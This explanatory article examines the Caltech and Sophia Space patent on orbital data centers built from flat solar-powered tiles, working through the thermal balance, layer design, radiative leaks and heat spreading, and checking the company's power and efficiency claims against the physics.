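# The Caltech and Sophia Space patent on passively cooled orbital data centers

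## What Caltech and Sophia Space announced, and why cooling in orbit is hard

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Sophia Space, a startup in Pasadena, California, jointly own US patent 12,679,564, "Space-Based Data Centers", which the US patent office granted on July 14, 2026. The patent describes an orbital data center, meaning one or more satellites that mainly do computing for users on the ground or for other spacecraft. In this design, the satellites consist of flat tiles that make their own electricity from sunlight and shed their heat without pumps. Sophia Space (2026) announced the grant on July 30. The company and Caltech think the system could help them launch data centers by the early 2030s, according to The Star's *AI data centres in space?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

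The patent names seven inventors. John Brophy, Jonathan Sauder, Timothy McElrath and Douglas Sheldon work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA center that Caltech manages, and Don Hunter is retired from JPL. Sergio Pellegrino is a Caltech professor who develops large structures that unfold in space. Leon Alkalai spent 32 years at JPL before founding Sophia Space, where he is chief technology officer. Alkalai told GeekWire that all the inventors hold equity in the company, so any of them who endorses the design has a financial interest in its success.

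No tile had flown by the time of the announcement. Reim reported in *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat* that the first is due to launch in 2027 on a satellite built by Apex. In November, Sophia Space (2026) announced its first deployment in space, which consists of software running on several satellites operated by Kepler Communications. EconoTimes noted in *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) that the company had released no performance results. Because the software runs on Kepler's satellites, the trial doesn't test whether a tile stays cool.

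### The tile

A tile is a slab one meter square and one centimeter thick. *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), the published application that led to the patent, describes its layers from the sunlit face to the dark one. Solar cells cover the side toward the Sun. They can reach 100 °C or more, so a thermal break, a gap of mostly empty space, keeps them from warming the electronics. Behind the gap, a thin circuit board holds processors, memory and power converters, spread out sideways instead of stacked. A highly conductive heat spreader touches the chips and distributes their heat over a wider area. The last layer, an aluminum radiator, sheds the heat as infrared light. Each chip draws power from the solar cells close to it and passes its heat to the radiator directly beneath it. Alkalai told GeekWire that there is "no power, no thermal, no copper wires" between tiles, only optical fiber for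 data. The company sells the design as TILE, for Thermal Integrated LEO Edge, where LEO stands for low Earth orbit.

Press reports disagree about the tile's size. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* gives one square meter and one centimeter thick, as does a caption credited to the company in AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026). Boyle, in *Sophia Space wins a patent for cool orbital data centers*, described a tile four inches square with four processors. GeekWire carried the same article, so the smaller figure comes from a single writer. The patent application's figures rule out that smaller size. By its estimate, 817 square centimeters of solar array supply the 25 watts that one processor needs. A four-inch square, at about 103 square centimeters, would yield roughly 3 watts for all four processors. The application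 also gives an example with 259 watts of total solar power, which at the same rate takes about 0.85 square meters of array, consistent with a tile one meter on a side.

### Why companies want computers in orbit

The pressure to put data centers in orbit comes from constraints on the ground. Data centers will account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand between now and 2030, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, and their power needs worldwide could double by the end of the decade. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, lists limited power supply, delays in connecting to the grid, and rising demands on land and water as obstacles to new sites. Pan (2026), in the World Economic Forum article *The hype is real for space-based data centres.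 So are the challenges*, cites a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area.

The inventors made much the same case in their application, with older numbers. Data centers used an estimated 480 to 660 terawatt-hours in 2021, or 2–3% of the world's electricity, and those in the United States consumed 175 billion gallons of water that year. The application also cites a semiconductor industry projection that computing will need more energy by 2040 than the whole world produces. This projection extends a growth curve beyond what is possible, and the inventors use it to argue that energy will come to limit computing.

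Clouds don't block sunlight in orbit, and a satellite in the right orbit is almost always in the Sun. Such a satellite needs few batteries, while a solar plant on Earth relies on them to deliver power after dark. It also uses no farmland.

How much sunlight a satellite gets depends on its orbit. Low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometers, is the cheapest to reach, and a satellite there circles the planet roughly every 90 minutes. On most paths it spends part of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. This interrupts its power and makes the hardware expand and contract with every pass, which Pan counts among the causes of failure. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of this. It runs nearly over the poles, and its plane turns slowly through the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, that plane follows the line between day and night, so sunlight is nearly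 constant, though short shadows return for some weeks of the year. The application proposes a sun-synchronous orbit between 400 and 1,000 kilometers up, preferably at 800, where there is little air drag, traffic or radiation. It also puts batteries in some of the tiles for times when something blocks the Sun. Alkalai's phrase "constantly powered by solar energy" is therefore only approximately true, and only in a dawn-dusk orbit.

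Other companies are also pursuing orbital computing. SpaceX asked US regulators in February 2026 for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered computing satellites, and Blue Origin requested nearly 52,000 in March, according to IBM. The startup Starcloud has already launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 processor. Tokos (2026) notes in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* that SpaceX used the idea of orbital data centers to pitch its shares to the public, while doubts remained about how to cool a large data center in space.

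A second, more modest reason to compute in orbit is to process satellite data there. Satellites collect terabytes of data a day, and sending all of it down is slow. A computer in orbit could sort through the images and transmit only what matters. Payload reports that Sophia Space expects this business to come first, with help for data centers on the ground as a long-term goal. A few tiles could serve a handful of observation satellites, but to relieve the grid, the company would have to match the hundreds of megawatts of a large site on the ground, which takes many thousands of tiles.

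Some critics reject the grid argument. Bill Powers, an engineer who testifies for consumers before US utility regulators, called such projects "just a distraction" in The Star's article. Other opponents in the article warned of more debris in orbit and higher power costs. Matthew Buckley, a physicist at Rutgers University, accepted in The Intercept (2026) that processors could run in space but objected to the cost of keeping them from melting, an expense that leaving them on the ground would avoid.

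### Why a vacuum does not cool them

Heat leaves a hot object in three ways. In conduction, it passes into whatever the object touches. In convection, a fluid such as air or water carries it away. In radiation, the object emits it as light, which at ordinary temperatures is infrared and invisible. Data centers on the ground depend on conduction and convection. A chip warms a metal plate, and air or water carries the heat from the plate out of the building.

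A satellite touches nothing and has no air around it, so it can shed heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Conduction and convection can still move heat inside the spacecraft. Nearly all the power a processor uses becomes heat, so a satellite with a megawatt of computing has to radiate about a megawatt continuously.

Chips need to shed heat quickly, but a vacuum is among the best insulators there are, which is why a thermos flask has one between its walls. Promoters often say that cooling will be easier in space because space is so cold. Pan quotes the usual figure of -270 °C, which is correct, but the cold doesn't help much. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compared servers in orbit to "little volcanoes" in a talk reported by Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). Ali Hajimiri, an electrical engineer at Caltech, objected in The Intercept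 to the "general notion of a cold vacuum of space". The cold does help in one way, because a radiator that faces deep space gets almost no heat back. How much heat the radiator gives off depends on its temperature, its area and the kind of surface it has.

Pan cites a Starcloud white paper's estimate that a radiator at about 20 °C, emitting from both sides, sheds about 633 watts per square meter. Water cooling on Earth removes heat from AI chips more than a thousand times as fast. At 633 watts per square meter, a one-megawatt data center, a thousandth the size of the largest now planned on the ground, would need about 1,600 square meters of radiator, roughly the area of a hockey rink. A hotter radiator emits much more heat, but the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, and chips make errors and then fail as they warm up.

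A data center in orbit needs enough radiator area and a way to move heat to it. Most large spacecraft move heat with a pumped loop, which carries fluid past the electronics and on to a radiator. The International Space Station uses ammonia to carry heat to radiator wings that stand apart from the solar panels, and the system can reject 70 kilowatts. A loop lets engineers put all the computers in one place and the radiator wherever there is room. But they have to launch the pump, pipes and fluid, and supply the pump with power. The pump also has to last, because repair is unlikely.

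Passive cooling uses no pump or other powered parts. Heat moves through solid material, or through sealed heat pipes in which a fluid circulates by itself, and then radiates away. This design is simple and has little that can break, but the farther heat has to travel through a solid, the thicker and heavier that solid must be.

Pan uses this point to argue against turning the back of the solar array into the radiator. Heat from the processors would have to travel to the far edges of the panel, and a conductor thick enough to carry it there would weigh too much. That objection is sound for a satellite with its chips in one box, but it is much weaker for a tile, where the chips are spread over the panel and the heat from each has only a short way to go. Pan grants that cooling gets easier when designers spread the processors over the radiating structure. However, fast data links between distant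 chips are hard to build, and every processor needs its own radiation shield. Sophia Space has in effect made cooling easier and networking harder, and whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the computers are supposed to do.

The company's two leaders describe the difficulty somewhat differently. Aerospace America's *No Fans Needed* reports that Rob DeMillo, the chief executive, told an aerospace conference in January 2026 that cooling servers in orbit was not a concern. In the same talk, he called thermal management the chief constraint on the architecture. Alkalai speaks of "a very tough problem to solve". The remarks are compatible if DeMillo meant that designing around heat from the start leaves less to worry about later, though a flight will still have to confirm that.

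### From beaming power to beaming data

The tile began as part of a plan to send electricity to Earth. In 2013 the Donald and Brigitte Bren Foundation funded what became Caltech's Space Solar Power Project, led by Pellegrino and two other professors. Payload reports that the grant was $100 million. The project aimed to collect sunlight in orbit, where it is steady, and beam the energy down wirelessly. It first did this on a small scale in 2023, when it transmitted power from a spacecraft to the ground.

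The physics worked, but DeMillo told Payload that the economics "didn't quite work out", and that Alkalai then asked what would happen if "we put a server on this thing". Power from orbit has to become radio waves or laser light, cross the atmosphere, and turn back into electricity at a receiver before it reaches a substation. If a computer in orbit uses the power, only its results have to come down, and Alkalai told The Star that sending data is much easier and cheaper than sending energy. Solaren, another company in the field, is still pursuing the original plan. It says it is about to sign a contract with a utility and wants to sell power from space within a decade.

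Alkalai left JPL in 2021 to work in startups and says work on the tile began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year of the release, Alkalai says, demand for computing power had jumped and "our reason to exist just skyrocketed". The decisive moment came when the team compared the sunlight that the front of a tile absorbs, the power that the chips need and the heat that the back can radiate, and found that the three could balance.

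Accounts differ on where the invention originated. GeekWire traces the tile to the Caltech solar project. The company's release, reprinted in full as Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*, says the invention came out of an internal JPL program for high-risk ideas outside the laboratory's missions, and Brophy also describes the architecture as JPL work. Both accounts are probably right about different parts of the design. For the methods of folding a satellite for launch, the application refers to two earlier patents by Pellegrino and colleagues on compactible structures, so that part clearly draws on earlier Caltech work. The application's larger aim is a "space server farm" with a power level of about 100 megawatts. Most of the inventors came from JPL, and the release says the data center was developed there.

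In June 2023, Alkalai founded Sophia Space within Mandala Space Ventures, a Pasadena firm that sets up space companies, to commercialize the invention. The patent began as a provisional application that same year, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *When the Cloud Leaves Earth*. The full application followed in October 2024.

Along with the patent, Sophia Space announced that it would fund more research at Caltech, though the release didn't give the amount. Pellegrino and students there will work on heat management and on lightweight structures that unfold in orbit, both for future Sophia Space data centers. A single tile can launch flat, but the satellite described in the application measures 60 meters on each side and would have to fold to fit inside a rocket.

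## Balancing sunlight, computing power and heat in one tile

Alkalai told GeekWire that the "eureka moment" behind the tile came from "basic math". That math can be redone for a single square meter, because each tile generates its own power and sheds its own heat. A larger satellite adds solar cells and radiator area in the same proportion, so a result for one tile holds for thousands, as long as they lie in one plane and don't radiate onto each other.

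An object in orbit settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as it gains it. NASA (2023) lists four sources of heat for a satellite: direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth (albedo), infrared emitted by the Earth (planetshine), and the satellite's own equipment. The satellite loses heat only by radiation. When it gains more heat than it radiates, it stores the difference and warms up until the two rates are equal. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the sunlight stays constant for months at a time, so a tile can reach a steady temperature and stop storing additional heat.

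### The law that sets the temperature

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the radiated power in watts. ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, which is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. σ (sigma) is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the area in square meters. T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

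A radiator emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a small rise in temperature lets it shed much more heat. A radiator at 51 °C is only 15% hotter than one at 9 °C on the absolute scale, but it emits 74% more. Designers of satellites with little radiator area therefore want to run the radiator hot. But hotter chips have less timing margin, leak more current and wear out sooner, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

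Emissivity depends on the surface, but the patent application describes the radiator only as aluminum cladding. Bare aluminum is a poor emitter, with an emissivity of about 0.1 or less, and a square meter of it would have to reach nearly 190 °C to shed the heat of one tile. Paint or a thick anodized layer solves this problem by raising the emissivity. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, expects an emissivity above 0.9 for an orbital radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), which analyzes a very similar sandwich of cells, chips and radiator, assumes 0.92. A value of 0.9 for both faces of the tile is reasonable, at least while the coating is new.

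### The sunlit side

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a square meter facing the Sun directly receives about 1,361 W of sunlight. Solar cells are dark and absorb some 90% of this, or 1,225 W. The example tile in the application turns 259 W of that into electricity, and the other 966 W becomes heat in the cells.

Almost none of that heat can go backward, because the thermal break is in the way, so it has to leave through the front. Turning the law around to find the temperature gives

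T = (966 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 371 K, or 98 °C.

Cells that made 300 W would run a little cooler, at 94 °C, because more of the absorbed energy would leave as electricity. Infrared from the Earth also adds about 47 W to the front face, and about 18 W leaks through the thermal break toward the electronics. Including both flows brings the cells of the 259 W tile to about 100 °C, which is consistent with the inventors' figure of "approximately 100 degrees C or more". A cover glass with an emissivity of 0.85 would bring the cells to about 105 °C.

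### The dark side

The 259 W of electricity goes to the processors, memory, switches and power converters, and practically all of it ends as heat. A processor doesn't store energy in the answers it computes, and the light that leaves through the optical fibers carries very little. All this heat has to go out through one square meter of radiator. If nothing else warmed the radiator, its temperature would be

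T = (259 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 267 K, or -6 °C.

The Earth also heats the tile somewhat. In a dawn-dusk orbit the tile faces the Sun and stands edge-on to the planet, so each face sees half of the Earth's disk. At an altitude of 800 kilometers, the Earth fills about 22% of the radiator's view, allowing for the slanting angle. The planet emits roughly 240 W of infrared per square meter. The radiator absorbs about 90% of the infrared that reaches it, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. It therefore takes in 0.22 × 240 × 0.9, or about 47 W per square meter.

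Reflected sunlight adds almost no heat on this side, because only the night half of the Earth is in the radiator's view. Direct sunlight would add much more. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) subtracts all such absorbed heat from what a radiator can emit, and concludes that a satellite with megawatts of computing must keep the Sun off its radiators almost entirely. A tile needs no separate sunshield for this, because its solar cells shade the radiator.

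The last contribution is the 18 W that leaks from the hot cells, a figure that assumes reflective coatings on both sides of the gap. The radiator's total load is then 259 + 47 + 18 = 324 W, and

T = (324 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 282 K, or 9 °C.

So the back of a tile in full sun, with all its processors running, is about as warm as a wine cellar. This result assumes that heat spreads evenly over the square meter, which a real heat spreader only approximates. The temperature isn't very sensitive to the coating's emissivity. If years in orbit lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8, the radiator would warm to about 16 °C.

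The choice of orbit matters more. In an orbit that crosses the noon side of the Earth, the tile would pass directly between the planet and the Sun, with its radiator facing the ground. It would absorb about 170 W of infrared instead of 47 W, and the radiator would warm to about 33 °C, not counting reflected sunlight. That is still acceptable for electronics, but the temperature would swing during every orbit.

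A more powerful tile runs hotter. At 500 W of electricity, the load on the radiator is 565 W and the temperature is about 51 °C. The actual load and temperature would be slightly lower, because cells that convert so much energy to electricity would be cooler and leak less heat.

At the application's power level, a tile is more likely to get too cold than too hot. When the processors stop drawing power, the energy stays in the solar cells, which warm to more than 120 °C. The back of the tile then receives only the leaked heat and the Earth's infrared, so the radiator of an idle tile in full sun would be at -70 °C or lower. This fits DeMillo's description in Aerospace America, in which the tile's power supply has to cover "modest heating" for the batteries and memory as well as computing.

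### Why power runs out before cooling does

Processors generally slow down or shut off to protect themselves between 85 and 105 °C. The chip is always hotter than the radiator, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* divides the difference into four temperature drops, which occur inside the chip's package, where the package touches the cooling hardware, along the fluid loop, and across the radiator panel. A tile has no fluid loop, which leaves three drops. With the radiator at 9 °C, they can total 76 °C before the chip reaches 85 °C. With the radiator at 51 °C, they can total 34 °C.

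One square meter of solar cells can't supply more heat than one square meter of radiator sheds at 60 °C, a temperature chips tolerate. At that temperature, the radiator emits 629 W per square meter, which leaves 564 W for the electronics after subtracting the Earth's infrared and the leak. To exceed 564 W, the cells would have to turn more than 41% of the incoming sunlight into electricity, and no cells in regular use on satellites come near that efficiency.

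Even a failure of the insulation wouldn't change this. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd calculated the temperature of a flat panel in full sun with mining chips mounted directly on its back and no thermal break. The cells' efficiency doesn't matter in that case, because the electricity they produce turns into heat in the chips. The panel absorbs about 1,380 W, radiates from both faces and settles at 59 °C. Todd treated the panel as a perfect absorber and emitter and left out the Earth. With 90% absorption, an emissivity of 0.9 and the Earth's infrared on both faces, the temperature is about 64 °C.

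The tile's average radiator temperature can't exceed that number as long as the cells convert less than half of what they absorb. The thermal break keeps most of the solar heat on the front, which lowers the back's temperature from 64 °C to 9 °C at 259 W. If a panel still ran too hot, Todd says, an operator could tilt it away from the Sun, though it would then generate less power.

Angeris used the same balance to calculate how much of the panel's back a radiator needs. With chips and radiator at about 57 °C and cells that yield 150 W per square meter, it needs 22%. The tile in the patent application produces 259 W, which raises the share to 38%, or about half once the Earth's infrared, the leak and the lower emissivity are included. Sophia Space uses the entire back, so its radiator can run much cooler than Angeris's.

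The common objection that a vacuum makes it impossible to cool computers in orbit fails for this geometry. The tile can easily radiate its heat because 259 W is very little computing for a square meter. However, these calculations do not show that a heat spreader one tile wide can move heat from a small, hot chip to the far corners of the panel.

### What a tile can run

The inventors' example uses the Qualcomm AI 100, an accelerator card that performs up to 200 trillion integer operations per second on 25 W. They divide the 259 W among the tile's four quads, about 64 W each. Power converters lose a fifth of that, leaving 51 W, enough for two cards. Three of the quads hold processors and the fourth holds batteries and network switches, so a full tile would carry six cards drawing 150 W in total.

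One card covers 51 square centimeters, about 6% of the area of the solar cells that power it, so space isn't a constraint. The rest of the area is available for memory, wiring and spreading the heat.

Sophia Space has since moved to Nvidia hardware. Payload reports that each tile can power four Jetson Orins, small computers made for robots and other machines that work away from a data center. The largest Orin module draws up to 60 W, so four need 240 W at full load. A tile that generates 259 W and loses a fifth in conversion delivers 207 W. To run all four at full speed, the company would need either better cells than the application assumes or converters that lose less than about 7%.

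A single tile couldn't power a data center processor such as the Nvidia H100, the type that Starcloud flew, which draws up to 700 W. After conversion losses, one H100 would need the output of 3.4 example tiles, and even an ideal tile would supply only 500 W. Cooling would be less of an obstacle. If wires brought in the missing power from elsewhere, one square meter of radiator would shed the 700 W at about 77 °C. The chip could then be only slightly hotter than the radiator, which would require an excellent heat spreader, but shedding the heat would be physically possible. The power supply rules out this arrangement because Alkalai's design runs no copper wires between tiles.

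A larger tile would avoid this limit. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* considers panels of one to four square meters and mostly assumes one large enough to supply its computing module with 1 kW. At about 400 W per square meter, that requires 2.5 square meters, which could run an H100 with its memory. The heat would have farther to travel, so the design uses a vapor chamber, a flat sealed vessel in which evaporating fluid carries the heat sideways. Sophia Space's one-square-meter tiles keep the heat's path short but limit the company to modest chips, unless it divides large computing jobs among many of them.

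### Checking the megawatt

The patent application and the company both describe one-megawatt satellites, but with different areas. The application's module measures 60 by 60 meters and harvests and uses approximately 1 MW. That is 278 W per square meter, or 20% of the incoming sunlight, which is close to the figure for the example tile. The satellite bus, its own solar array and a set of network switches occupy a square at the module's center, 10 meters on a side, which leaves 3,500 square meters for tiles. At 259 W per square meter, the tiles produce 907 kW, close to the 1 MW given in the application.

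DeMillo told Payload that a 1 MW array takes about 2,500 tiles, and he gave the same count for a full data center in the Aerospace America report. Each tile would have to generate 400 W. Other accounts of the company's plans put the megawatt at 2,000 tiles, which means 500 W each. For every case the radiator temperature follows from the balance, with 65 W added for the Earth and the leak:

| Case | Electricity per square meter | Share of incoming sunlight | Radiator temperature |
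|---|---|---|---|
| Example tile in the application | 259 W | 19% | 9 °C |
| 1 MW from a 60 m by 60 m module | 278 W | 20% | 13 °C |
| 1 MW from 2,500 tiles | 400 W | 29% | 36 °C |
| 1 MW from 2,000 tiles | 500 W | 37% | 51 °C |

A radiator could handle any of these, but it is less certain that solar cells could. The best cells in common use on satellites are triple-junction cells, which stack three layers that each capture a different part of the spectrum and together convert about 30% of sunlight at room temperature. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* assumes cells of this kind and puts the load on the back of its panel at 368 to 402 W, depending on the orbit. Taken per square meter, that is 27–30% of the sunlight, under assumptions the paper describes as nearly ideal.

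A tile's cells run hotter than room temperature, though. Triple-junction cells lose roughly a sixth of their output at 100 °C, which lowers their efficiency from 30% to about 25%, or 340 W per square meter. Gaps between the cells reduce the output further, as does radiation damage over the years. The 19–20% in the patent application is therefore cautious, and existing cells can meet it with some margin for aging. The count of 2,500 tiles is optimistic, because at 340 W each the satellite would need about 2,900, and more toward the end of its life.

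With current solar cells, 2,000 tiles would not produce enough power. The cells would have to convert 37% of the sunlight while hot, so the figure of 2,000 makes sense only if the company expects much better cells by the 2030s or means tiles larger than one square meter. The company could keep the design and use 2,900 tiles instead, but they would cost about 45% more to build and launch.

The application's megawatt is the power that the whole module generates and uses, whereas data center operators on the ground usually quote the power that their computers can draw. With six 25 W cards on each of 3,500 tiles, the processors would get 525 kW, about half of that megawatt. The inventors' target for 100 modules is around 600 exa-operations per second, where "exa" means a billion billion. With the tiles in their example, 100 modules would reach 420 exa-operations per second.

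### How much of the power reaches the processors

According to Payload, DeMillo said that a Sophia Space tile can use 92% of the energy it generates for computing, compared with 66 to 72% for systems with active heat pumps. This is the company's best-known figure, and Payload's account of it is the clearest. Trend Hunter's *Sophia Space Unveiled TILEs to Passively Cool Orbiting CPUs* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly 92%.

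Aerospace America reported the claim differently. According to its account of DeMillo's talk, about 92% of a data center's power on Earth goes to "HVAC systems and computing", and the passive design reduces that to 8%, leaving the rest for computation. This can't be correct as written, because it includes computing in both the 8% and the remainder. The most likely explanation is that DeMillo gave the same split as in the Payload interview, 92% for computing and 8% for everything else, and that the two numbers were matched to the wrong categories.

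The 92% figure is a design goal. When DeMillo gave it to Payload, the company had just closed a funding round and had not yet built or ground-tested its first two tiles.

DeMillo's 92% is also hard to reconcile with the patent application, in which conversion alone takes 20% of the power before any reaches a processor. The six cards on the example tile use 150 of 259 W, or 58%. The inventors' target of 600 exa-operations per second would raise that share to 75%, with three million of the Qualcomm cards drawing 75 MW of the 100 MW available. DeMillo's figure may leave out conversion losses and count only what remains after heaters, switches and control electronics have drawn their power. About 74% of the generated power would then reach the chips. The company may also have found better converters since 2024. At 92%, a 259 W tile would deliver 238 W, almost exactly what four of the largest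 Orin modules draw.

The split between power lost in converters and power used in processors doesn't affect the tile's temperature, because both warm the radiator equally. It matters for the economics, since it determines how much computing the company gets from each square meter it launches.

DeMillo's comparison with other satellites depends on how they are cooled. A heat pump, like a refrigerator, uses a compressor to raise heat to a higher temperature so that a smaller radiator can shed it, and the compressor needs a lot of power. A pumped loop that only circulates fluid needs much less. The 66–72% figure may be fair for a satellite with heat pumps, but a satellite with a simple loop would come closer to the tile.

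Data centers on the ground are more efficient than Aerospace America's account suggests. Their operators measure efficiency by dividing a site's total power by the power its computers use. If computers use 92% of the power, the ratio is 1.09. Google already reports about the same ratio for its own data centers, including cooling.

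## Carrying heat from the chip to the radiator

In full sun, with 259 W of electricity, a tile's radiator settles at an average of about 9 °C, but only if almost none of the heat from the solar cells reaches the electronics and the heat from a few small processors spreads over a whole square meter. The layers inside the slab that do this have to fit within one centimeter.

### The layers from front to back

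*Space-Based Data Centers* describes the tile as a stack of eight layers. From the sunlit face to the dark one, they are:

| Layer | Job | Material in the application | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | Generate power and radiate their own waste heat | Cell type left open | Triple-junction, silicon or perovskite-silicon cells |
| First support film | Backs the cells and forms one wall of the gap | Kapton, 7 microns | Other thin films |
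| Thermal break | Keeps the cells' heat from the electronics | Empty space with flexible supports | Insulating material |
| Second support film | Forms the other wall of the gap | Kapton, 7 microns | Other thin films |
| Circuit board | Holds and connects the components | Flexible polymer board | Rigid boards with folding joints |
| Electronics | Compute and convert power | Processors, memory, power converters | Batteries and network switches in support areas |
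| Heat spreader | Carries heat sideways from the chips | Thermal pyrolytic graphite | Heat pipes or microfluidic channels |
| Radiator | Emits the heat as infrared light | Aluminum cladding | The spreader's own outer surface |

Kapton is a plastic film that tolerates extreme cold and several hundred degrees of heat. A square meter of 7-micron film, about a tenth the thickness of a human hair, weighs about 10 grams. The circuit board sits on the sunny side of the components, so the chips face the spreader and their heat doesn't have to cross the board, which conducts heat poorly.

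A Sophia Space tile is only one centimeter thick, which leaves little room for electronics. The similar panel in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* is 6.4 mm thick, including a 4 mm empty gap. With the same gap, a 1 mm spreader and a thin aluminum skin, a Sophia Space tile would have about 4.5 mm left for the board and its components. Bare chips fit into that space, but a complete computer module with its connectors and metal cover may not, so the company probably has to repackage the Nvidia hardware it plans to use.

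### Why the empty gap needs a mirror

An empty gap stops conduction and convection but not radiation. The hot film behind the solar cells emits infrared light across the gap, and the film on the other side absorbs it.

For two large flat surfaces that face each other, the leak per square meter is

leak = σ × (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴) ÷ (1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ − 1)

The symbols are those of the Stefan-Boltzmann law, with 1 for the hot surface and 2 for the cold one. The formula doesn't include the width of the gap, so a 0.5 mm gap blocks radiation as well as a 4 mm one, as long as the two sides never touch.

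With the hot side at 100 °C and the cold side at 17 °C, two perfect emitters would exchange a net 697 W per square meter. Ordinary surfaces with an emissivity of 0.9 would exchange about 570 W, more than twice the electricity the example tile generates. If both surfaces have an emissivity of 0.05, the heat leak falls to 18 W, because shiny surfaces emit little infrared and reflect most of what reaches them.

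The application gives the films' thickness but mentions no shiny coating. Bare Kapton this thin lets part of the infrared through, so the back of the cells would radiate onto the circuit board almost as if the films weren't there. A layer of aluminum fixes this if it faces the gap. Henninger (1984), in *Solar Absorptance and Thermal Emittance of Some Common Spacecraft Thermal-Control Coatings*, lists an emissivity of 0.03 for an aluminized Kapton tape. For a Kapton film 6 microns thick with the aluminum behind it, the figure is 0.45, because the plastic itself emits. If both films had their plastic sides toward the gap, the leak would be about 200 W. Aluminum on just one of the facing surfaces would reduce it to 35 W.

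Such film is easy to buy. Dunmore's *Aluminized Kapton Film* lists thicknesses from 7.6 microns, with aluminum on one or both sides. *Thermal Properties of Double-Aluminized Kapton at Low Temperatures*, a NASA preprint, describes film coated on both sides as common in spacecraft insulation. The inventors may have thought the coating too obvious to mention.

A tile without the coating would still work. The 570 W leak was calculated with both sides at fixed temperatures, but a leak that large would cool the cells and warm the back. In the example tile, the cells would settle at about 79 °C and the radiator at 47 °C, with about 230 W crossing the gap. The warmer radiator would halve the 76 °C margin between the radiator and the temperature at which processors' thermal protection starts. In a tile that generates 500 W, the coating matters much less because the back is already nearly as hot as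 the front. Leaving it out would warm that radiator only from 51 °C to 59 °C.

The usual alternative on spacecraft is a blanket of 10 to 20 reflective layers. The *NASA Passive Thermal Control Engineering Guidebook* (Liles and Amundsen, 2024) puts the effective emissivity of such blankets between 0.005 and 0.1. The gap with two coated walls has an effective emissivity of 0.026, so it insulates about as well as a decent blanket. According to NASA, blankets also lose most of their insulating value when compressed, so they are poorly suited to a slab one centimeter thick. The agency adds that inside a spacecraft, shiny tapes or coatings often insulate as well as a blanket and take up less space.

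The application also allows solid insulation in the gap, but this would insulate worse than leaving the gap empty. Aerogel, among the best solid insulators, conducts about 0.005 watts per meter per degree in a vacuum, so four millimeters of it would leak roughly 100 W per square meter at the same temperatures.

Plastic posts 4 mm tall that covered 1% of the tile would conduct about 40 W across an otherwise empty gap, twice as much heat as would radiate between coated films. The wires from the cells to the electronics also conduct heat, because metal that carries current well also carries heat well. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* therefore connects several cells in series. This raises the voltage to between 10 and 50 volts and lowers the current, so the wires can be thinner.

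The same paper deliberately sets its heat leak at 80 W per square meter. Its preferred cells, made of perovskite and silicon, become less efficient as they warm, dropping from about 30% at 25 °C to 25.4% at 85 °C. Letting some of their heat escape through the back keeps them near 70 °C and warms the radiator to about 35 °C. The best amount of insulation thus depends on the cells. Cheaper, more heat-sensitive cells might work better with a less effective thermal break, while triple-junction cells allow a nearly perfect one.

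### Spreading the heat of a small chip

The application's example processor, the Qualcomm AI 100, produces 25 W of heat over an area of 51 square centimeters. If all that heat left through the patch of radiator directly beneath the card, the patch would have to reach about 280 °C. The heat spreader prevents this hot spot by carrying the heat out to the 817 square centimeters of tile whose solar cells power the processor. A radiator of that size can shed the 25 W, plus the heat from the Earth and the solar cells, at about 19 °C.

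Heat only flows outward if the middle is hotter than the edge. A simple model treats the card as a disk at the center of a larger disk. Heat enters evenly over the small disk and leaves evenly over the large one. The temperature difference between the center and the rim is then

ΔT = Q × ln(b/a) ÷ (2π × k × t)

Q is the heat in watts, a and b are the radii of the two disks, k is the spreader's conductivity and t is its thickness. For the Qualcomm card, a is 4.0 centimeters and b is 16.1 centimeters.

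Pyrolytic graphite is carbon in flat, well-aligned layers. It conducts heat extremely well along the layers but poorly across them. *Advances in Thermal Technologies Using Pyrolytic Graphite Sheet* (Ralphs, Sinfield and colleagues, 2023) gives its conductivity as 1,500 watts per meter per degree along the sheet and only 17 through it. The paper also gives its ratio of conductivity to density as ten times that of a common aluminum alloy, which implies a conductivity of about 210 for the aluminum. With these values, the temperature drops about 4 °C between the card and the rim in a graphite spreader 1 mm thick, and about 26 °C in an aluminum one of the same thickness.

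The low conductivity across the layers hardly matters, because the heat crosses only a millimeter in that direction and the temperature drops by less than half a degree.

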